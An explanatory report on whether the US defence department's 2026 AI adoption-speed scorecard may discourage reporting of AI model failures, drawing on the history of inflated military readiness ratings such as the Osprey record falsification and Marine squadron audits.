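# How adoption-speed scorecards can corrupt safety reporting on deployed AI systems

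## What is an adoption-speed scorecard, and what does it reward?

An adoption-speed scorecard is a set of measures that ranks or rewards teams for how fast they deploy artificial intelligence (AI) and how much people use it. Some companies now set such targets for their staff, but the clearest public example comes from the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025. On 9 January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, signed the department's AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). In it he ordered the whole force to become "AI-first" and told his officials to measure the pace of that change every month.

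The people who report those measurements are also well placed to see an AI system go wrong. A project leader who reports that a tool has reached ten thousand users may also know that it sometimes invents supply figures, but the scorecard records only the user count.

### The measures

Hegseth built the strategy around seven Pace-Setting Projects, each under a single accountable leader. In Swarm Forge, military units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI-enabled systems. Agent Network applies AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to battle management. Ender's Foundry covers simulation, Open Arsenal covers intelligence, and Project Grant covers deterrence. GenAI.mil gives about three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents brings AI agents into office work. Every military department,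 combatant command and defence agency then had 30 days to name at least three more projects to start soon after these. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, scores the projects.

| Measure | Who compiles it | Who reads it | What a low score costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment velocity and operational cycle time of the Pace-Setting Projects | CDAO | The deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, monthly | A poor showing before both officials; no set penalty |
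| Rank of the follow-on projects "by speed and impact" | CDAO | The same two officials, monthly | A low place in a list that sets commands and agencies side by side |
| New models deployed within 30 days of public release | CDAO, with the vendors | Officials who buy future models | Lost contracts for a slow vendor |
| Usage and mission impact | CDAO | Officials who decide on funding | Less money, or retirement of the tool |
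| Use of AI in exercises and experiments | The memorandum names no one | The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation | A review of the exercise's funding |

In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define velocity and cycle time, which he promised would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the Pentagon's own report of the event. On an ordinary reading, velocity is how soon a team gets a new version to users, and cycle time is how long one round of a task takes, such as the interval between spotting a vehicle and offering a commander options. Dropping a needed check improves both measures as much as dropping a needless one, at least until something breaks.

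The 30-day rule for new models should be the easiest measure for outsiders to track, since vendors' release dates are public. In the same speech, Hegseth announced that xAI's model Grok would go live on GenAI.mil later in January. The Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) dates the Pentagon's announcement of military versions of Grok and ChatGPT to 31 August. The timing is still somewhat unclear, because *Agent Network*, an August overview from the defence-industry events organiser Potomac Officers Club, already lists OpenAI and xAI among the platform's suppliers. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors, expects the rule to favour suppliers that update most often. It also expects the Pentagon to cut back or end underperforming efforts sooner.

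Usage probably carries the most weight, because it affects funding. Hegseth wanted decisions about future resources and which tools to retire to rest "principally" on usage and mission impact. He didn't define mission impact, which could include harm, whereas usage is already measured. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that the number of personnel using commercial AI tools had grown from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that this is about 43% of the workforce, though whether the work is any good remains an open question.

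It is also unclear what the 1.5 million figure counts. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes them as daily users, but the April figure that Potomac Officers Club attributes to a Pentagon official, over 1.2 million "discrete users", may include anyone who has logged in once. The same overview reports that personnel created more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents in the five weeks after a tool for building them arrived, but that count doesn't show how many of the agents worked. The CDAO, which counts the users, also recruits them through a task force that sends technical experts to help operational units adopt AI, as Collins (2026) describes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*.

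The CDAO also runs the projects, and its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, oversees their execution, according to its website. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary and is now under Michael. Some analysts feared that the move would make AI less prominent. Mapes told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had made AI more prominent and freed the office to work much faster. He may well be right, but the move also means that Michael both receives the monthly reports and heads the organisation that writes them. As sole chief technology officer, he leads a group of bodies that includes the Test Resource Management Center, according to Holland & Knight.

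Scores of this sort are self-assessments, which are ratings or reports that a unit or team makes about its own condition or product. They can mislead even when they are honest. Rogelberg relays a story from Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, who asked a short-staffed team to write a report for Congress with GenAI.mil. About a week later the team told him that it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". It may have been, but the team was judging its own work for a superior who had asked it to use the tool, and he then repeated its judgment publicly.

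### What the scorecard leaves out

A model failure is a harmful, wrong or unintended output or action of an AI system in use. A failure report is a record of a model failure that someone sends to a person who can act on it. Hegseth did not ask for a count of either. His memorandum contains no error rate, incident log or tally of tools withdrawn because they were faulty. The word "failure" appears once, where the projects are told to show "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". That seems to refer to experiments that do not work out, rather than to fielded systems that mislead their operators.

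Other parts of the memorandum could still bring model failures to light. Hegseth wanted teams to put AI into operators' hands and gather feedback "within days not years", and operators who have just received a bad answer are among the best sources on such failures. Project leaders must also demonstrate their progress every month, and a live demonstration can expose a failure to its audience. But the memorandum names no office to receive operators' feedback, has no rule for keeping it, and does not factor it into the ranking. As far as the text specifies, the feedback goes no further than the team that built the tool, which can repair the fault fastest but also has the most to lose if the fault becomes known.

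### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and will remain one. He wrote that commercial models improve so quickly that the Pentagon cannot work with versions that are months or years old, and that its people must learn faster than an enemy can adapt. He therefore concludes, in the memorandum's most quoted line, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

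The text does not make clear what Hegseth meant by the last word, "alignment". AI researchers use it for the match between what a model does and what people intend. In government writing it more often means agreement among offices or policies, and Hegseth uses "aligned" that way elsewhere in the document. He was accepting either some misbehaviour by models in exchange for speed or, much more mildly, some untidy coordination among offices.

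People outside the Pentagon have also argued for faster adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the department remains stuck in experiments, even where AI has proven results, while China's military adopts it faster. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, uses the Army's fitness test to show how slowly the institution moves in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Work on a new test began in 2013, and the Army settled on it in 2025. He thinks a major war would remove many of the obstacles to AI, but perhaps too late, because new doctrine, training and supply chains take time that such a war might not allow.

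Fast adoption may also improve safety. If a newer model is more reliable than the one it replaces, an office that is slow to adopt it leaves its staff with the worse tool. Use in the field also exposes faults that laboratory tests would not have found.

All of this supports fielding AI quickly, but not hearing less about what goes wrong. Hegseth's own emphasis on "learning speed" supports reporting problems, because a team can only learn from faults that somebody mentions. Steckler, who wants faster adoption, also wants feedback mechanisms that "reward candor".

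### Testing as a blocker

The memorandum lists "blockers" for officials to eliminate, including contracting and hiring rules, limits on data sharing, authorisations to operate (the formal permissions to run a system on a military network), and test and evaluation. To deal with them, Hegseth had the under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board can waive requirements that come from the Pentagon's own policy but not those set by statute, and it can pass any blocker upwards for immediate resolution.

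In his speech Hegseth went further, promising a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Lopez, writing for the Pentagon, paraphrased this as eliminating "naysayers". A tester who asks for another month because a model keeps misreading imagery is doing the job properly. Some superiors may still see that tester as a naysayer, and the leadership's language does not help the tester.

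The law professor Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days is an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building frameworks for testing systems throughout their lives. She also noticed that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace a requirement the board has waived. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) think that many of the barriers the board removed were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate AI nearly as fast as it has removed barriers.

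Testing has not stopped. Potomac Officers Club reports that in April Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the CDAO, publicly praised the office's test and evaluation team for its work on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. Steckler would keep and modernise testing, with more money for test environments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then work around it. If so, a bad tool should lose users and eventually score poorly on a measure of usage, which gives defenders of the scorecard some support. But this correction works only where operators notice the errors and feel free to stop using the tool. Plausible but false answers are hard to notice, and operators have limited freedom to stop when an exercise can face a funding review for leaving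 AI out.

### Assurance enters in June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets out a policy with four pillars for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Under "adoption", agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available without delay. "Adaptation" means fitting commercial technology to government use, and "accountability" makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. Under "assurance", agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and support this with testing.

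This is more than the January memorandum had. The directive defines reliability as a system's ability to do what it must, without failure, under given conditions, and nobody could show that a system meets that definition without some record of its failures. A policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, was due within 90 days, by 3 September. Standard testing methods were due for White House review within 120 days, by 3 October. The directive also defines "AI incident response", which covers the detection and analysis of malfunctions as well as attacks. The phrase occurs nowhere else in the public text, so that text doesn't assign the task to any official by that name, though a classified annex may.

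Kane and Chaudhry object that the directive names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are right about the money but slightly overstate the lack of responsibility. Trump told specific officials, including the secretary of war and the director of the National Security Agency, to write the assurance strategy and the testing methods, but he did not say who would apply those methods to a particular tool before or after it reached its users.

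Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, view the directive more favourably in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, but cautions that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Horowitz finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the directive.

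### The July deadline

Hegseth gave the Pace-Setting Projects six months, until 9 July 2026, for a first demonstration by the users who would take them over. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status, though the public record is less clear than their account suggests.

GenAI.mil had been running since December 2025, before the memorandum existed. For Swarm Forge, officials could cite an exercise at Camp Blanding in Florida, in which one operator commanded three types of armed drone. Less than a week after the memorandum, an official described it to DefenseScoop (2026) as "the first-ever kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil". The targets were inflatable tanks, according to Potomac Officers Club. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* reported that a larger event with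 25 companies was scheduled for 22 to 26 June. One participant, Lockheed Martin (2026), has confirmed that it showed its swarm software there that month.

It is less clear whether Agent Network met the deadline. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the project's launch in June. But much of the release is in the future tense, including its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and it describes no demonstration by users. For the remaining four projects, the August overview by Potomac Officers Club gives aims but no results. So the claim that the Pentagon missed its deadline is too strong for Swarm Forge and GenAI.mil, but seems about right for most of the others, unless they held their demonstrations in secret.

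A late demonstration isn't in itself bad news for safety either. One team may be late because it did little, and another because it found a fault in June and stopped to fix it. Both would have the same deployment velocity, so a reader of the monthly report would need another column, or a frank conversation, to tell them apart.

### The question about reporting

Under-reporting is the share of failures that nobody reports. If *F* failures occur and people report *R* of them, it equals (*F* − *R*)/*F*. The Pentagon's scorecard contains neither number, and *R* alone would not be enough, because ten failure reports in a month could mean ten failures or a thousand. Between December and June the stated number of users rose almost nineteenfold, so a steady count of failure reports would have meant a sharp drop in reports per user. That could be because the tools had improved or because people had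 stopped reporting failures.

A failure can go unaddressed because the operator never notices it or because the office that receives the report does nothing. It can also happen because someone who notices the failure worries about the project's standing and budget, and so stays silent or softens the report. Better testing would help with the first problem, and better management with the second. The scorecard most directly affects the third, since it may influence what that person decides to write. Does rewarding speed make people less likely to report the failures they know about?

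## How is a military readiness rating made?

US military units have long had to report their own weaknesses to the officers above them, so their reports are a good place to study how scorecards can corrupt reporting. A readiness rating is a unit's own grade of how well it can carry out its mission. On the American scale, a C-1 unit can do everything it exists to do, while a C-4 unit needs more people, equipment or training before it can carry out its mission. C-2 and C-3 lie between them, and units that the Army is reorganising or re-equipping may report C-5 instead.

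The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010) describes the Army's method. *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, explains it for Congress. A 2022 edition of the Army document has replaced the 2010 one, so some of the figures may have changed.

### Four areas and the lowest score

Each unit has an official document that lists the soldiers and equipment it needs. To rate personnel, the commander compares that list with the soldiers who are available, with those who are both available and qualified for their posts, and with the available leaders in five categories of rank. The worst of the three results becomes the personnel level.

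For equipment on hand, the unit similarly compares the number of items it holds, or could have within 72 hours, with the number it needs. Equipment condition is the share of those items in full working order, by the standard in the technical manual. In both areas, the most important items, such as an armoured unit's tanks, also get a separate check.

For training, the commander judges whether the unit is trained, needs practice or is untrained in each of its essential tasks. These judgements earn three points, two points and one point respectively. If *a* tasks are trained, *b* need practice and *c* are untrained, then:

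training score = 100 × (3*a* + 2*b* + *c*) / 3(*a* + *b* + *c*)

The 2010 bands turn these percentages into levels:

| Level | Soldiers available | Available and qualified | Equipment in full working order (except aircraft) | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90–100% | 85–100% | 90–100% | 85% or more |
| 2 | 80–89% | 75–84% | 70–89% | 70–84% |
| 3 | 70–79% | 65–74% | 60–69% | 55–69% |
| 4 | 69% or less | 64% or less | Under 60% | Under 55% |

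A single untrained task also keeps the unit at level 3 or below for training, however high its score.

The C-level starts as the worst of the four area levels, so a unit with level 3 in training and level 1 in the other areas begins at C-3. The commander cannot change an area level, but can change the C-level in either direction if another C-level's definition fits the unit better. A battalion commander can move it by one level without approval, but needs a colonel's approval for two levels and Army headquarters' approval for three.

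Commanders have this power for good reasons. Herrera points out that discipline, morale and some aspects of leadership matter to readiness but are not in the formula, and that commanders may consider them when they adjust the grade. A fully staffed battalion with very low morale may deserve a worse grade than the formula produces.

### A worked example

For example, a battalion might need 500 soldiers and have 40 vehicles. On the first count, 395 soldiers are available and 27 vehicles are in full working order. As in Herrera's illustration of the formula, the commander judges two of the five essential tasks trained, two in need of practice and one untrained. These three results are all at level 3 and every other measure is at level 2 or better, so the battalion is rated C-3.

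Before sending the report, the staff review it again. Five soldiers on a course elsewhere could be back within 72 hours, so the staff now count them as available. An inspector decides that a worn part on one vehicle is just within the standard. The commander thinks back to the last exercise and raises the task rated "untrained" to "needs practice".

| Area | First count | Level | Second count | Level |
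|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 395 of 500 (79%) | 3 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 2 |
| Equipment condition | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 3 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 2 |
| Training | 11 of 15 points (73.3%), one task untrained | 3 | 12 of 15 points (80%), none untrained | 2 |
| C-level before adjustment | | C-3 | | C-2 |

The commander may then decide that the battalion's experienced sergeants make up for its remaining gaps, and report C-1. Nobody has come back from the course, repaired a vehicle or done any more training. Yet each decision is defensible, and a commander could make all of them in good faith.

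The small revisions also remove a safeguard, because a battalion commander needs a colonel's approval to raise a rating from C-3 to C-1 but not from C-2 to C-1.

The final adjustment is the easiest of these steps to notice, because the report still shows level 2 in three areas beside an overall C-1. The steps involving the five soldiers and the vehicle are harder to spot. The Army's software draws much of its data from central records, and headquarters checks commanders' reports against those records for discrepancies. But central records may not show whether a soldier could get back in three days, or how close a part was to failing inspection.

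### Where judgement enters

The rules themselves allow some of the leeway over who and what counts as available. Soldiers who have not completed their medical examinations count as available unless a medical or dental official has examined them and advised in writing against deployment. Commanders separately list soldiers who count as available but whom they would leave behind, for instance because of serious personal problems, and that number does not affect the personnel level. So a unit can have a personnel level of 80% and still expect to deploy with fewer than 80% of its soldiers. A commander can also count a substitute for a missing piece of equipment if a colonel agrees.

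Up to a year before it reorganises, a unit may get permission to measure itself against what its future structure will need instead of what its current one needs. But the U.S. Army ruled out permission where the switch would lower the rating for personnel or equipment on hand from level 3 or better to below level 3, so a unit in that position kept the better grade.

The date of the count also matters. Routine reports describe the unit as it stood on the 15th of the month, which gives the staff a reason to hurry repairs in the second week. A commander may also count resources that should arrive within 72 hours if the unit receives a mission, as long as a formal plan or a superior confirms them. The Army limits the benefit of timing repairs this way by requiring a new report within 24 hours whenever a level changes. A battalion that drops from 28 working vehicles to 27 must therefore file a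 new report, but the rule doesn't apply to one that drops from 35 to 28, because it stays at level 2 despite losing a fifth of its working vehicles.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already criticised the width of the bands in *Military Readiness* (2003), objecting that a single grade could cover ten percentage points or more. The top personnel grade ran from 90% to 100%, as it still did in the 2010 rules, so our battalion could have anywhere from 450 to 500 soldiers available and get the same grade. For equipment condition, level 2 spans twenty points. The bands hide large differences within a grade and make tiny ones at the edge look important, and the edge is also where a commander has most to gain from a second count.

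Training leaves the most room for judgement, according to Herrera. Units differ in how often they train, what ranges they have and how large their exercises are, so two commanders may use the same word for quite different performances. In 2010 the Army tightened the rules by barring units with an untrained task from the top two levels. This stops a high average from hiding a serious gap, but it also makes the rating depend more on whether the commander calls a task "untrained" or "needs practice".

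Deployed units have even more freedom because they may send a shorter report, in which the commander normally judges the area levels directly instead of calculating them.

### From the unit to Congress

The report first goes up the administrative chain to Army headquarters. Superiors can correct calculation errors and add comments, but they may not change the grade. This formally protects the commander's view, though a general who wants a better grade has to get the commander to report it. The Army keeps the detailed figures and the commander's remarks in its own database. But brigades and other large formations combine the levels of the units below them, and a reader who sees only the combined level cannot tell how far short each battalion fell.

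The Army's database then feeds the systems that the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense use. The main one is the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS), which combines two assessments. The first is the C-level, inherited from an older system, which records whether the unit has what it needs. In the second, the commander answers "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" to whether the unit can perform each essential task. No formula produces these answers, but a commander who reports both C-4 and an overall "yes" has to explain why the shortages don't matter.

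The meaning of the middle answer, "qualified yes", has changed. In the Army's 2010 rules, it meant that a unit should be able to do the task to standard but had not yet shown it. In the Pentagon's 2019 definition, which Herrera reproduces, it means that the unit can do all or most of the task under most conditions. An officer comparing old and new reports could therefore mistake an untested unit for a partly capable one.

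Congress had ordered a comprehensive new system by April 2000, but GAO found in 2003 that DRRS was still only a concept, with full capability planned for 2007. The Pentagon continues to revise it, and ExecutiveGov (2024) described updated guidance on registering units and assessing their missions. Department of Defense policy is that readiness reporting should be standard across the services, but Herrera found that they used different methods to calculate even the share of aircraft able to fly missions. An Air Force F-35 squadron's figure might therefore not be comparable with that of a Navy squadron flying another version of the jet.

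The readiness reports sent to Congress left out much of the explanation behind the ratings. In 2003 the Joint Staff and the services combined readiness assessments from across the military to brief a council of senior officials, and the Pentagon prepared its quarterly report to Congress from those briefings. GAO had found in 1998 that the quarterly reports reflected the briefings accurately. However, the reports described problems and remedies vaguely and omitted how much money the Pentagon had set aside for particular remedies. They named individual units with low ratings, but often without the exact percentages behind the grades. They also covered only 11 of the 19 extra indicators that Congress had required.

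The Pentagon disagreed, replying that the reports were comprehensive and that spending more time on them would be counterproductive. The reports did contain a great deal of data, but GAO had complained that nobody had explained the data or linked them to the problems in the text, and a longer annex would not have fixed that.

### Do superiors judge commanders by the ratings?

The Army told its officers in 2010 that the unit status report "is not a performance report card" and that nobody "should" use it to evaluate or compare commanders. "Should" is weaker than a ban, and in the same passage the Army used "will" for the commander's duty to report accurately. The Army also said it expected no commander to report a higher status than the unit's resources allowed.

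The rule would be hard to follow in any case, because superiors need the ratings to plan operations and allocate resources. A colonel who compares three battalions' reports to decide which gets the spare parts can't easily forget them when assessing the commanders.

According to GAO's 2003 review, auditors and oversight bodies questioned the thoroughness and reliability of the Pentagon's readiness reports for more than a decade up to 1998. Congress also saw contradictions between the reports' assessments and what military personnel observed in the field. This is good reason to distrust some of the ratings, but it doesn't establish that commanders feared for their careers. Wide rating bands, late data and honest optimism could produce the same contradictions.

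Commanders can also have a reason to make their units look worse than they are. The Army bases resource decisions partly on the reports, and Herrera writes that Congress often uses readiness levels to decide how much money defence needs, so a poor rating may bring help. The Army therefore warned commanders against both exaggerating and hiding deficiencies. On the Pentagon's AI scorecard, by contrast, a tool with low usage can lose its funding, so the financial incentive is to show high usage.

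## Did readiness ratings rise under pressure from above?

There is good evidence that some readiness ratings have been higher than the real condition of the units. There is much less evidence that ratings have risen without an equal improvement in that condition, and investigators have rarely traced a false rating to pressure from above. Critics of readiness reporting often combine these three issues when they say that commanders inflate their ratings because their superiors want good news.

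"Rating inflation" means either a rating that is higher than the actual condition warrants or ratings that rise over time without an equal improvement in that condition. "Command pressure" means demands or expectations from superiors that make sending an unfavorable report harmful to the sender.

An auditor needs different evidence to show that readiness ratings are inflated, that they have become more inflated, and that command pressure is the cause. A squadron might report 75% of its aircraft ready when the true figure is 60%, and two years later report 85% when the true figure is 70%. It has overrated itself by 15 points both times, but the ten-point rise is real. To show that ratings have become more inflated, the auditor has to know the true condition at two dates, which is rare. To blame command pressure, the auditor must also exclude vague rules, poorly trained clerks and honest optimism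 as explanations.

In the 1990s Congress saw contradictions between official readiness ratings and accounts from the field, but these bear only on the first claim, that ratings were too high. In March 1997 GAO told Congress that official reports had sometimes indicated a higher state of readiness than those accounts seemed to warrant. This support is moderate because the accounts were complaints to visiting congressional staff, not measurements. GAO did not say that ratings had risen, and the shortcomings it listed were in the design of the system. The reports captured a single moment, used too few indicators and could not measure how well forces from different services would work together.

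### What officers have admitted

Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers who worked at the U.S. Army War College, give a much more detailed account of pressure in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They start with a 2002 War College study, which found that the Army required company commanders to fit 297 days of training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies in the deployment cycle could complete all their mandatory tasks. Each company therefore had to admit that it had fallen short or send a false report, and Wong and Gerras argue that the Army seldom accepted the admission.

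They then spoke with scores of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff officers and former battalion and brigade commanders. Some began by denying that they had ever sent a false report, but usually hinted otherwise after about 20 minutes. One captain recalled that the smartest member of a nine-man squad would take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. A colonel described a brigade report due on Friday. The battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, so the companies had to describe events that had not happened yet.

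Most of the examples concern training and paperwork, but one captain talked about vehicles. For months the captain's unit reported that 90% of them were ready, although the captain expected them all to break if ordered to move the next day. The captain said the figure meant nothing and "literally was just filling a box on a slide". Some of the vehicles may have met the formal standard on the day of the count, but the captain didn't claim that they had.

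The people who received such figures often distrusted them. When Wong and Gerras asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, one officer on the Army staff replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." Another said that nobody believed the data. Distrust limits the damage from an inflated figure, but a reader in the Pentagon can't tell which figures are inflated, so the accurate ones lose credibility too.

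Some officers blamed the sheer number of demands, and others described a fear of standing out. One imagined a company commander who truthfully reports that 85% of the unit has taken a course, while every other commander claims 100%. Another compared officers to vultures, ready to pounce on whoever told the truth while the Army was shrinking. This is command pressure even if no superior asks for a lie, because comparison with other units is enough to hurt a commander who reports truthfully.

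In the same discussions, several officers distinguished sharply between reports they thought useful and reports they thought "dumb", so we shouldn't assume that officers falsify everything. They promptly sent accurate requests for casualty evacuation, and one officer took more care over information that a commander would use than over figures for the staff. A readiness rating can affect which units get spare parts and missions, so many officers might put it among the reports that deserve care, though the captain with the vehicles clearly did not. We therefore can't use Wong and Gerras's many stories about training certificates to estimate how often C-levels are false.

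Wong and Gerras also had no random sample, did not count how many officers admitted to each practice, and did not check any report against records. Their work is strong evidence that false reporting occurs and that officers of several ranks regard it as normal. It is fairly good evidence that pressure contributes, because the people who sent the reports said so. It provides little evidence about whether there was a rise. Wong and Gerras believe that the growing number of demands has made matters worse, but they also quote a 1970 Army War College study that described inaccurate reporting as "rampant".

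A 2019 survey dealt more directly with readiness. The transition team for the Army's new chief of staff, General James McConville, gathered views from more than 400 people at seven installations. According to Task & Purpose, which obtained the team's document, the team concluded that the drive for the highest levels of readiness had led some leaders to report it inaccurately. But "some" doesn't indicate how many, and the team's director, Lieutenant General Eric Wesley, acknowledged that the survey was not scientific. The team also asked people what the Army was doing wrong, which made the survey useful for finding problems but poorly suited to measuring how common they were.

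Soldiers in that survey also rated themselves and their units as less ready for war, despite the Army's increased focus on readiness. If official ratings had gone up over the same period, the contrast would suggest inflation, but Task & Purpose does not report that comparison.

### The Osprey records

Records can show whether a particular report was false. The best-documented case involves the MV-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Two Osprey crashes in April and December 2000 killed 23 Marines and put the programme in danger of cancellation. Someone then secretly recorded Lieutenant Colonel Fred Leberman, commander of the Osprey squadron at New River, North Carolina, telling his Marines that "the reason we need to lie or manipulate the data" was that the programme was in jeopardy.

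The Pentagon's inspector general held 700 interviews and examined 3,000 maintenance documents and more than 219,000 emails. CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* reports that the investigation found members of the squadron had falsified maintenance records and readiness data from 20 December 2000 to 11 January 2001. Leberman had perceived pressure from his superiors and believed he was doing what they wanted, but investigators found no evidence that any senior officer had ordered or suggested the falsification. A few other officers knew about it and did nothing. The falsification came after both crashes and did not contribute to either.

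This case provides the strongest evidence that pressure can produce false ratings, because investigators had the records, recorded evidence of the motive and the power to search computers. It also shows that a commander can act on what he thinks his superiors want. The stakes were unusual because the squadron's figures could affect whether the aircraft program continued. In that respect, the squadron was more like a project team on the Pentagon's AI scorecard than like an ordinary battalion.

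The confirmed falsification involved one squadron and lasted about three weeks. It may have gone on longer. News On 6's *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* quotes an anonymous letter to the Navy secretary's office, dated 12 January, in which a self-described mechanic alleged that it had lasted more than two years. The inspector general's summary did not confirm that. Ospreys had been grounded since the December crash, so during the confirmed period a failed take-off could not have exposed an aircraft falsely recorded as ready. The Marines later charged eight officers with violating military rules, according to Flight International's *USMC officers face action over false records probe*.

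A decade later, the inspector general examined the records of six Osprey squadrons for fiscal years 2009 to 2011. Breaking Defense's *Marines Brush Off DoD IG Criticisms Of V-22 Readiness Reporting* (2013) reproduces the counts from the unclassified summary.

| What the auditors checked | Wrong, incomplete or badly prepared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Status entries for aircraft temporarily out of the count | 167 of 200 | 84% |
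| Maintenance work orders | 112 of 907 | 12% |
| Equipment condition in readiness reports | 199 of 265 | 75% |
| C-level information in readiness reports | 127 of 265 | 48% |

The top row matters because changing which aircraft are counted can change a squadron's rate. The services leave an aircraft out of the count while it undergoes long repairs at a depot. If six of a squadron's 12 aircraft work, its rate is 50%. If it wrongly lists two of the broken ones as out of the count, its rate becomes six out of ten, or 60%. The published summary says the errors made the rates unreliable, but not whether they mostly raised or lowered them.

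Some errors made aircraft look better than they were. Marine Corps Times (2015), which obtained the full report, describes a squadron that listed an Osprey with a dead battery as fully mission capable for two weeks before anyone replaced the battery. The DoD Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) warned that officials could have deployed squadrons that were not prepared. The Marines replied that input errors were a known problem, and that every deployment had gone ahead on time with working aircraft.

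The inspector general attributed the errors to poor training, commanders who did not verify reports, and too little emphasis on reliable data, but did not list command pressure. Marine Corps Times adds that the rates ran from 45% to 58%, against a goal of 82%. Commanders determined to please their superiors would presumably have reported rates closer to the goal. But an audit of paperwork is a poor way to discover motives. A commander who had deliberately skewed a report would have reason to blame poor training, and in 2001 the truth came out only because of a secret recording.

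The programme office reported that the Osprey's readiness rate rose from 53% in 2010 to 68% in 2012, according to Breaking Defense. The inspector general had found the data for part of that period unreliable, so the size of the real improvement is unknown. By 2015 the Marines had added refresher training and new controls on inventory reports, but their spokesman told Marine Corps Times that they still had no measure of how accurate their reports were.

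The DoD Inspector General's *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018) found similar problems in ten other Marine squadrons, which flew F/A-18 fighters or CH-53E helicopters. Nine of the ten had not reported their present state. Some had used the previous month's average, and one had used a seven-day forecast. Five had overstated the number of working aircraft by one to three. The auditors spotted this because one part of a report gave a higher number than another part. An attentive superior could have spotted it too, but the officers responsible for checking the reports said they gave them only cursory reviews.

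The auditors again blamed unclear guidance and weak oversight. They did not choose the squadrons at random, so the results do not show how common inaccurate reports were across the Marine Corps. They do show that some reports were too high, and that superiors caused some of the inaccuracy without asking for better numbers. For example, one commander used a 30-day average because officials above the squadron told him to.

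During the audit, Marine headquarters also changed the standard. Squadrons had needed a set number of aircraft that could fly all their missions, but now they needed a set number that could fly at least one. If five of a squadron's 12 aircraft could fly all their missions and nine could fly at least one, its count would go from five to nine without a single repair. The inspector general noted that the change let commanders give more detail about each aircraft, which was a legitimate reason for it. Still, anyone who compared the figures from before and after would see a rise caused by the new standard rather than by any improvement in the aircraft.

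### Expired certificates in the Pacific

In 2017, US Navy ships in the Pacific had several collisions, some of them fatal. In September, GAO told Congress that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June, including certifications for seamanship. The share had been 7% in January 2015, according to CNN (2017). Navy Times (2017), which obtained a copy of the testimony, reported that more than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been expired for at least five months.

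The certification records for these ships grew worse as training lapsed, and GAO could count the lapses because they were on file. This is evidence against citing the ships as an example of false readiness reporting, as people sometimes do. The pressure from above was to keep ships at sea. Since 2006 the Navy had doubled the number of ships based overseas, and the schedules of those in Japan included no dedicated training periods.

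We can't tell from the figures whether the ships' overall ratings were too high, or whether a lapsed certificate contributed to any particular collision. But they show that honest records are not enough if the people who read them keep sending the ships out. Unlike ratings, certificates expire on a fixed date unless someone renews them, so a lapse shows up without anyone having to report it.

### The order to reach 80%

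In September 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, ordered the services to make at least 80% of their F-16, F-22, F-35 and F/A-18 aircraft mission capable within about a year. A mission-capable aircraft can fly and perform at least one of its missions. The order comes close to an experiment on command pressure because it set a numerical target and a deadline for closely watched aircraft.

Air Force Times' *Mattis orders fighter jet readiness to jump to 80 percent* gives the starting rates for the Air Force's aircraft. Defense News (2019) and FlightGlobal report what officials said as the deadline approached. The last column comes from GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), which averaged the rates over every day of fiscal 2019.

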